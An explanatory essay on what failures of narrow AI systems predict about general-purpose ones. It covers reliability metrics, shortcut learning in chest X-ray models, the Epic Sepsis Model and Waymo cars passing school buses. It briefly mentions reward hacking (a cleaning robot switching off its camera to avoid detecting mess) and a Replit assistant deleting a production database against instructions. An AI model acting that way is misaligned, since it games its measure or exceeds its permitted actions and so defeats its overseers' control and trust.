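# Reliability and oversight failures in narrow AI systems, and what they predict about general systems

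## Narrow systems, general systems and what counts as a precursor

A narrow AI system does one job that its developers defined and tested it for, such as reading chest X-rays, playing Go or driving a car. A general-purpose system can do many tasks that nobody built it for separately. Today it usually runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of text. Narrow systems have been used in hospitals and on public roads long enough to leave a record of failures, such as Waymo's driverless taxis driving past stopped school buses. In many of these failures, a system did well in testing but badly once conditions changed, or the people responsible for it did not correct it in time. Companies now give general-purpose systems work with serious consequences, but the record of their failures is still short, so it matters which of the older failures,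 if any, predict the newer ones.

### A difference of degree

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes narrow AI as "specialised to perform one specific task or a few very similar tasks". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose system as one that can perform a wide range of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do so. It classes self-driving cars as narrow and leaves them out.

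Some systems are hard to classify as narrow or general. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, although it works only on the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to other jobs in biology. Under the interim report's rule, a specialised model still counts as general-purpose if its developers derived it from a general one. An X-ray reader made by training a general model further on radiology images would therefore count as general-purpose, even though its use is narrow.

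"Narrow" is ambiguous because it can mean that a system performs few tasks or that it operates in a limited range of conditions. A chess program has one task, and the rules fix every possible position. A robotaxi also has one task, but it can encounter almost anything on the street. Nobody can list in advance every situation it will face, and the same is true of a general-purpose agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions, often with software tools, to complete a task). In that respect, the robotaxi is closer to the agent than to the chess program.

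Experts who distinguish narrow AI from general AI do not always keep the two separate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) excludes the risks of narrow AI from its scope but uses evidence about narrow systems throughout. This is sensible only if findings about narrow systems also hold for general-purpose ones.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it performs, including when conditions vary, and how limited the harm is when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and turns it into measurements for AI agents.

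Suppose two agents each complete 50% of a set of tasks on average. One always succeeds on the same half and always fails on the rest, while the other succeeds half the time on every task. To tell them apart, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, calculate (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, and average the result over all tasks. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0. A manager could give the steady agent the tasks it completes and keep the rest for people, but couldn't divide the work this way with the erratic agent because it is equally likely to fail on every task.

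Consistency of this kind is one of four dimensions in their scheme. For robustness they divide an agent's accuracy under disturbed conditions, such as a tool that times out or an instruction in different words, by its ordinary accuracy. Predictability is a matter of whether the confidence an agent reports matches its results. They score safety, in the limited sense of bounded harm, as

1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation),

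where a violation is a breach of a constraint such as a ban on destructive operations, and E is the average severity of the breaches that occur. They keep this score out of the overall average on purpose, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still average rather well.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The study used only two benchmarks and did not test deliberate attacks. Capability and reliability are also not fully independent, since an agent that completes every task every time is perfectly consistent, so the finding applies to systems that still fail fairly often.

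A narrow system with modest abilities can be very reliable within the range it was made for, while a much more capable general system can be unreliable. In people, success at hard tasks is a fair guide to success at easy ones, but it was a poor guide for the leading general-purpose systems of early 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that these systems could answer expert-level science questions but could still struggle to count the objects in a picture.

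### Where the question came from

Until the mid-2010s, much of the public debate about AI accidents concerned imagined machines far more intelligent than people. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to shift the debate to systems that engineers could experiment on. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the Google research blog post announcing the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

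The paper's running example is a fictional robot that cleans offices, and its five problems are grouped by where the design went wrong. First, the designers may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room may knock over a vase on the way (a side effect). A robot rewarded when it detects no mess may cover the mess up or switch off its camera (reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task). Second, the objective may be right but impractical to check often. The robot should treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. Amodei and colleagues call this scalable oversight. Finally, the objective may be right but the learning inadequate. The robot might try a wet mop on an electrical socket while it explores, or use in an office the harsh chemicals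 that worked on a factory floor.

In an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, Amodei said he used such simple examples because he wanted problems that researchers could test, correct and test again. He hoped that work on them would "start to shed light on the longer-term issues", and he thought that the extreme scenarios were largely the same problems in a far more powerful system. His argument that the lessons would transfer was plausible, but in 2016 nobody had general-purpose systems like today's to test it on.

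Five years later, *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the US Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorted failures into three types, drawing on an earlier framework from the AI company DeepMind. In a robustness failure, unusual inputs make a system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. This last type covers much that the cleaning robot example leaves out, including badly designed controls and operators who trust a machine too much. Most of the brief's cases are invented, though many are based on real incidents, so it gives no failure rates.

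### When conditions differ from the training data

Behind many robustness failures lies distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Let x stand for an input, such as a recording of speech, and y for the right answer, such as the words spoken. Distribution shift means that

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y),

or, in words, that the various pairs of input and right answer turn up with different frequencies in training and in use. Because P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), the difference can enter in two places.

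The inputs may change. In the interview with Conn, Amodei described speech recognisers that performed very well on unaccented American speech with a clean background and terribly on accented or noisy speech. A noisy recording of "good morning" should still be transcribed as "good morning", so P(x) has changed but P(y | x) has not. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

Alternatively, the relation between the input x and the right answer y may change. Suppose the cleaning robot finds a concert ticket on the floor. The day before the concert, it should put the ticket aside, but the day after, it can throw the ticket away. The ticket looks the same on both days, so P(y | x) has changed. The change would disappear if the robot's inputs included the date. Such shifts often arise because x is missing something that matters.

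When only the inputs change, engineers can partly correct for it by weighting each training example by P_deploy(x) / P_train(x). If a developer has 10,000 recordings, 1% of them noisy, and expects half of all recordings in use to be noisy, each noisy recording gets a weight of 50 and each clean one about 0.5. The 100 noisy recordings then determine half of the estimated error rate, which makes the estimate unreliable. With no noisy recordings, the method cannot estimate the error rate on noisy ones. Amodei and colleagues note more generally that the estimate becomes very unstable unless the training and deployment distributions are close.

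A change in the relation between inputs and right answers is harder to detect than a change in the inputs. Software can detect unfamiliar inputs without knowing any right answers, by comparing new recordings with old ones, but comparing ticket images cannot reveal that the right answer has changed. Developers usually have plenty of labelled examples from training and few or none from deployment, so Amodei and colleagues regard the assumption that P(y | x) has stayed fixed as both very strong and untestable. If it is false, the system can fail without anyone noticing.

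"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets two goals for a system whose inputs differ from its training data. The system should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. Missing the second goal may be more dangerous, because when a classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, no one has a reason to look at the scan again.

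### What human oversight requires

Human oversight is people's ability to stop or correct a system when it makes errors. The supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, have the authority to act (including controls that work), and have enough time. The barriers that Arnold and Toner describe under assurance fit fairly naturally into these four requirements, and the brief's invented scenarios show how each can be missing.

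In one scenario, set on New Year's Day, the software that distributes New York's ambulances starts sending calls from the whole city to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do not understand why, and they assume the decision will turn out well because the software's odd decisions have before. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. In another scenario, pilots notice a dangerous turn and pull back on the controls, but the autopilot's stabilising feature dampens their inputs, so they have formal authority over the aircraft but little real control. In systems that make and carry out decisions in microseconds, people do not have time to respond.

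Oversight needs all four steps, so the chance that it works is the chance of noticing an error, times the chance of understanding it once noticed, and so on. Even if each step succeeds nine times in ten, the supervisor corrects only about 66% of errors (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). This calculation slightly overstates the need for understanding, because a person can press a stop button without knowing what went wrong. But people who cannot tell an error from a clever decision tend not to press it, as with the dispatchers.

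The four requirements also differ in how much they depend on the software and how much on the organisation. How easily someone notices and understands an error depends partly on the software, and the time available depends on how fast it acts. Authority is largely up to the organisation, and an organisation that doesn't let its staff halt a narrow system may well not let them halt a general one either.

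### Precursors and resemblances

A precursor is a lesser failure that shares a causal pathway with a more serious one and so is evidence about its probability. How much evidence it gives follows from Bayes' rule. Let E be the narrow failure that someone has observed, and H the hypothesis that a general-purpose system will fail in some particular serious way. Then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

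If E is three times as likely when H is true as when it is false, observing E changes the odds of H from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which raises its probability from 10% to 25%. If the two failures only resemble each other and nothing connects them, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation doesn't change the probability of H, however alarming it was. The connection can be a technical mechanism that both systems share, or a human or institutional cause that affects both.

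The most direct link between failures in narrow and general systems is a shared technical mechanism. A speech recogniser and a large language model both learn by fitting patterns in examples, so both may go wrong on inputs unlike those examples. However, a system with a much broader training set may encounter fewer such inputs. Predicting its failures therefore depends on both whether the mechanism is still present and how often something will trigger it.

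Human and institutional causes of failure can recur even when the technology is entirely different. Arnold and Toner cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that used no machine learning. Its makers developed, tested and certified it under extreme time pressure because a rival had a comparable aircraft, and two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. The haste suggests that companies competing closely on AI may also release systems too early, although the aircraft's software is no guide to how a language model will behave.

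Mere resemblance is the easiest of the three relations to find. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, navigation apps send drivers into the path of a wildfire because their routing does not account for fire. Rabanser and colleagues mention a real case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. In both cases software did serious damage during an ordinary task, but the apps lacked a piece of information, whereas the assistant violated an instruction it had been given. Counting every bad route near a fire would therefore not help anyone estimate how often agents delete databases.

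A failure in a narrow system helps predict failures in general systems only if they share a mechanism or a human or institutional cause, and researchers disagree about how many narrow failures meet this condition. Even those that do may support only part of a forecast, because a serious accident usually needs several things to go wrong in turn. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint on extreme risks, points out that evidence for one step is not automatically evidence for the whole sequence. For example, a transcription system that mishears one word will probably mishear others, but this doesn't show whether an agent acting on the transcript could do anything irreversible, or whether a person would catch the mistake first.

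The absence of a failure in a narrow system is weaker evidence about general systems than its presence. Amodei and colleagues observed in 2016 that an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, and they suggested that this could explain why so few people had studied the problem. If they were right, a simple system may have avoided this failure only because it was too weak, so its clean record offers little reassurance about a stronger system.

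## Models that rely on cues found only in their training data

Training changes a model in small steps that bring its outputs closer to the right answers. These steps make the model rely more on any cue that predicts those answers, even one unrelated to the task. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Narrow and general systems both learn from examples, so shortcuts could mislead either kind. Much of the detailed evidence about shortcuts comes from medicine.

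### How training selects a shortcut

Suppose a developer trains a program to detect a lung disease from X-rays taken at hospital A, where half of the patients have the disease. A faint shadow appears on 90% of sick patients' images and 10% of healthy patients' images. Hospital A also sends most of its sick patients to one scanner, which prints a small mark in the corner of the image, so the mark appears at the same rates as the shadow. At hospital B, the shadow is just as informative, but the mark appears on 50% of both sick and healthy patients' images.

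For each training image, the program estimates the probability of disease. The training software then calculates a loss, a number that grows as the program gives less probability to the right answer, and changes the program's settings slightly to reduce it. A common choice of loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the program gave to the right answer. A program that reads only the mark does best by estimating 90% when it finds the mark and 10% when it doesn't. Its average loss is then

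−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33.

A program that reads only the shadow has exactly the same loss. The loss formula has no term for lungs or scanners, so minimizing it does not favor reading the shadow.

Training favours a program that reads both cues. If the mark and the shadow mislead independently, the program can be about 99% sure of disease when it finds both and 50% sure when it finds only one. Its accuracy is still 90%, but its loss falls to 0.18 because it is more certain when the cues agree. At hospital B, the mark contradicts the shadow in half of all cases, and the program has to guess in those cases, so its accuracy falls to 70%.

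| What the program reads | Loss at A | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only | 0.33 | 90% | 50% |
| Shadow only | 0.33 | 90% | 90% |
| Both, with equal weight | 0.18 | 90% | 70% |

Developers usually test a program on images they kept back from training. If those images also come from hospital A, all three programs score 90%. A developer who compares losses instead will choose the program that reads both cues over the one that reads only the shadow, which is the wrong choice for hospital B. Testing on images kept back from training can reveal overfitting, in which a program memorises its training images and does badly on any new ones, but it cannot reveal a shortcut that works just as well on the test images.

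D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described a broader form of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce several models that score equally well in testing but behave differently in use. Two teams at hospital A could follow the same procedure, changing only the random starting values, and one could end up with a program that relies on the mark while the other's relies on the shadow. Both teams would report 90%. Choosing between the programs would require a different test, such as one using images from hospital B or copies of the old images with the mark erased.

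### X-rays from other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) made this comparison with real data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on new images from all three sources. Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

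The network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also ranked patients much less accurately within each training source than across the two combined, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

This happened because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). More than 90% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs.

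To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, but the split between the hospitals varied. The network trained with 5% prevalence at each hospital had an AUC of 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. The network trained with 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH had AUCs of 0.899 and 0.641, respectively. A developer without the Indiana images would have concluded that the second network was much better.

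A network can exploit differences in prevalence between hospitals only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left and right. Hiding the token would not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

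Using images from only one hospital would not necessarily have solved the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency department images from ward images without error. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

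Networks trained only on images from NIH or only on images from Mount Sinai did about as well in Indiana as on new images from their own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the study could have missed a moderate drop. Where performance did fall between hospitals, some of the loss may come from differences in labelling, since Mount Sinai's labels counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The artificial groups are stronger evidence of a shortcut because the prevalence changed while the labelling stayed the same.

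During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained models on data in which an image's source completely determined its diagnosis label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated a typical data set of this kind by combining 408 COVID images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 images from NIH, none of which showed COVID. Any consistent difference between the two collections, medical or not, therefore predicted the diagnosis. Networks trained on this data set lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

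DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the loss. They tried simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning irrelevant cues, but these did no better. The loss might also have come from a difference in labelling, because published COVID images tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory test. When they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID on it, the loss remained.

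They also edited the images to see what the networks were using. When they swapped the left and right markers between an image with COVID and one without, the network's estimated odds of COVID fell by a factor of about 280 for the image with COVID and rose about a million-fold for the other. Almost no random patch of the same size had as large an effect. The experiment used one pair of images, so the exact factors mean little, but it shows that a medically irrelevant mark could decide the diagnosis. The networks probably used some real signs of disease too, since maps of the most influential regions sometimes covered the lungs.

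DeGrave and colleagues point out that testing a model at another hospital can miss its reliance on irrelevant cues that are present at both hospitals. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital. If COVID is more common among men in both the training data and the new data, a network that relies on sex will seem to have learned something about COVID.

More careful data collection removes some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that COVID images differed from others in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early data set that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three sets that medical professionals had curated. However, the researchers checked only those two cues, and DeGrave and colleagues had seen a large drop in performance even when all the training images came from one Spanish region. *A Pipeline for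 Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more images of the same kind may not help either.

Even a cue that works at every hospital can make a system useless. Zech and colleagues note that many of the NIH images of collapsed lungs also show a chest tube, which doctors often insert as treatment. A network that only detects the tubes could do well in tests at every hospital, but it would miss collapsed lungs in new emergency department patients, who don't have a tube yet. A warning system in hundreds of American hospitals appears to have had a similar weakness.

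### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by the medical software company Epic Systems, regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record and converts the sum into a probability. A logistic regression is much simpler than a neural network, but it can rely on misleading cues in the same way.

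Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

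Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. In effect, he said, Epic trained the model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when. His team used clinical criteria and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients and hospitals, though he did not think its own analysis was wrong.

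Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. It also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

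The point about the threshold is weak because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. The benefit to the 183 patients is real, but the model raised alerts in almost 7,000 stays, or about 38 for each of these patients. So many false alarms can lead staff to ignore the true ones.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether the model was picking up doctors' suspicions. The study used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, and found that in 85% of sepsis cases a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the study counted every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient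 met the criteria, and to 0.47, no better than guessing, with only those from before the first relevant order.

An order for a blood culture predicts sepsis, just as a chest tube predicts a collapsed lung, but it is of little use in a warning because the person who placed the order already suspects the disease. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, a co-author of the study, said she suspected that some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

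Some of the drop occurs because less is known about patients early in their stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and past records but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09 over the same two stages, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Lack of data may therefore explain more than half of the drop, and the orders the rest. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients. This is compatible with the Michigan findings, since an alert that only confirms a doctor's suspicion might still speed up treatment.

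Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version, though these tests did not all count the same scores. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common and patients had more conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill.

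In 2022, Epic released a second version that uses a more flexible method and that hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The second version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. It kept most of this advantage, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians' first relevant order. By this measure, the gap between testing and use has shrunk considerably.

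Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits without showing the scores to clinicians, so the model could not influence treatment. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they used only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. It fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. This drop is hard to interpret because the model's average precision (roughly, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis) rose at the same time from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the group of patients being compared had also changed.

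The AUC of 0.89 partly reflects the mix of patients, much as the mix of hospitals raised the AUC of Zech and colleagues' pooled network. In 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. Of the patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis, and the AUC within this group was 0.75. It is easier to distinguish patients who can go home from those who need admission than to predict which admitted patients will develop sepsis.

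The second version still behaves differently across health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. All four health systems had trained the model on their own data, and the study does not show how well it would perform without this step. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

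### Whether broader training removes shortcuts

Local training fits a model to one place, whereas developers of general-purpose systems train on data from as many sources as they can. In the invented example, adding an equal number of images from hospital B would be enough to stop the program from relying on the mark. In the combined data, the mark would match the diagnosis only 70% of the time, while the shadow would still match it 90% of the time. The program would therefore lower its loss by following the shadow when the two conflict, and it would be 90% accurate at both hospitals.

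Broad data therefore weakens a shortcut only if the shortcut fails somewhere in the data, which the chest tube does not. Adding data can also create a shortcut, as it did when Zech and colleagues combined data from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia. The number of images alone does not show whether the additional data breaks the link between the misleading cue and the right answer.

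Around 2020, researchers who worked on photographs began to measure the benefit of broader training more carefully. A model that does better on a standard test usually does better on unusual images too, so an improvement on unusual images doesn't show that a model copes better with change as such. They defined effective robustness as

(accuracy on the unusual images) − (accuracy that earlier models with the same standard score would have had on them).

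Suppose earlier models with 80% accuracy on ordinary photographs typically get 50% on sketches of the same objects. A new model that gets 80% on photographs and 65% on sketches has an effective robustness of 15 percentage points. If earlier models with 90% on photographs get 60% on sketches, another new model with those same scores has an effective robustness of zero, although it does better on both tests than the earlier models with 80% on photographs.

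CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. It lost far less accuracy on sketches and other unusual pictures than earlier models with similar scores on ordinary photographs. Its training data probably contained many sketches, however, so it may have done better partly because fewer of the test images were unfamiliar. This still helps people whose images resemble something on the internet, but hospitals have less reason to expect the same benefit because their scans are mostly private.

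### Frontier models on medical tasks

Later general-purpose models have had much broader training than CLIP and score very high on medical tests. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research study, examined how six leading models got their scores on six medical benchmarks. The researchers removed the images from questions that were supposed to require them, shuffled the answer options, and asked the models to explain their answers. The models sometimes chose the right answer without the image, or made up a justification for an answer about an image they had never received. Newer models could be as brittle as older ones, or more so, despite their higher scores.

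A model can sometimes get the right answer without the image by sound inference from the question's text, rather than by a shortcut. If a question describes a heavy smoker who has lost weight and is coughing blood, lung cancer is a sensible answer even without a scan. But such a question is a poor test of whether the model can read scans. To find out whether a model ignores an image it is given, researchers could replace the image with one that calls for a different answer, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers, and see whether the model's answer changes.

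*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max on written case descriptions. The researchers changed how the descriptions told the patient's story and compared the models' answers before and after. All four models remained good at recognising which cases were urgent, and only about 5% of these judgements changed. In a test involving contradictions, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases where the other three models stayed correct. Emotional language cut one of GPT-5's scores by 39%, from 6.53 to 3.98, the largest such drop among the four.

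The gap between these models' scores on original and altered questions is small for basic urgency and much larger for some other judgements. It also varies between models with similarly broad training, so breadth alone does not determine its size. Forty cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate for GPT-5, and newer models may do better or worse. Both studies altered test questions and did not compare a model's accuracy on patients from different hospitals, so they cannot show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by relying on a published score.

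The cause of the failures is also less certain than it was for the X-ray networks. A frightened tone in a case description, like the scanner mark, should not affect the diagnosis. It may do so because the model learned a shortcut from its training data, or because the developer trained the model to respond sympathetically to distress. Zech and colleagues could settle such a question by building new training sets that differed only in the prevalence of pneumonia. Outside researchers cannot do this with GPT-5 because they have neither its training data nor the means to retrain it.

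## Rare situations and the difficulty of proving reliability

A developer who removed every shortcut from a system would still have to show that it copes with situations it seldom meets. Average performance says little about these, because each kind of situation counts towards the average only in proportion to how often it occurs:

average success rate = Σ (share of cases of kind i) × (success rate on kind i).

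Suppose a driverless car always fails in one situation and never fails otherwise. If that situation comes up on one trip in 10,000, the car succeeds on 99.99% of trips. A company that tests it on 1,000 trips has about a 90% chance of never seeing the failure (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A fleet of these cars that makes a million trips will fail about 100 times.

### How much a clean record proves

Let p be the chance of failure on each trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the p at which this chance drops to 5%:

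(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 1,000 trips without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, 1,000 trips in a row without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. The car in the example fails on 1 trip in 10,000, so even if it completed all 1,000 test trips without a failure, the test could not rule out a rate about 30 times the real one.

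In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths. American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would therefore have to travel 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

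Injuries are much easier to study. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the same comparison.

Large commercial fleets have since made the mileage less of an obstacle. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that October, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. At that pace they would cover 275 million miles in a little over two and a half years.

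But the rule of three works only if every mile is an independent test of the same system. Waymo keeps changing its software, and a new release can introduce a failure that earlier miles could not have revealed. The miles are also not really independent, because thousands of cars run the same program and will tend to make the same mistake. Both problems arose in the autumn of 2025.

### Waymo and the school buses

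Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars had software for this, and also a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, with the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. Keeping out of a bus's way is usually good driving, and it became dangerous only in combination with the new predictions.

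Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received the release. That day in Atlanta, an unsupervised car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Given how many miles the cars were driving, the agency thought similar incidents had very probably already happened.

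Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a company safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. According to Government Technology, the district's lawyer wrote that five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still without the fix, since the installation took 12 days.

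The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA then emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district spokesperson said Waymo refused the district's request (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, but every car had received the new software three weeks earlier, so the recall changed nothing on the road. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and said that there had been no collisions. But there were 19 violations in Austin alone. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Atlanta schools had also recorded nine since May 2025. Software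 released in August cannot explain any that happened before then, so some of the violations may have had other causes.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus that had stopped to pick up students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, described the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The weather was clear and the road dry. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

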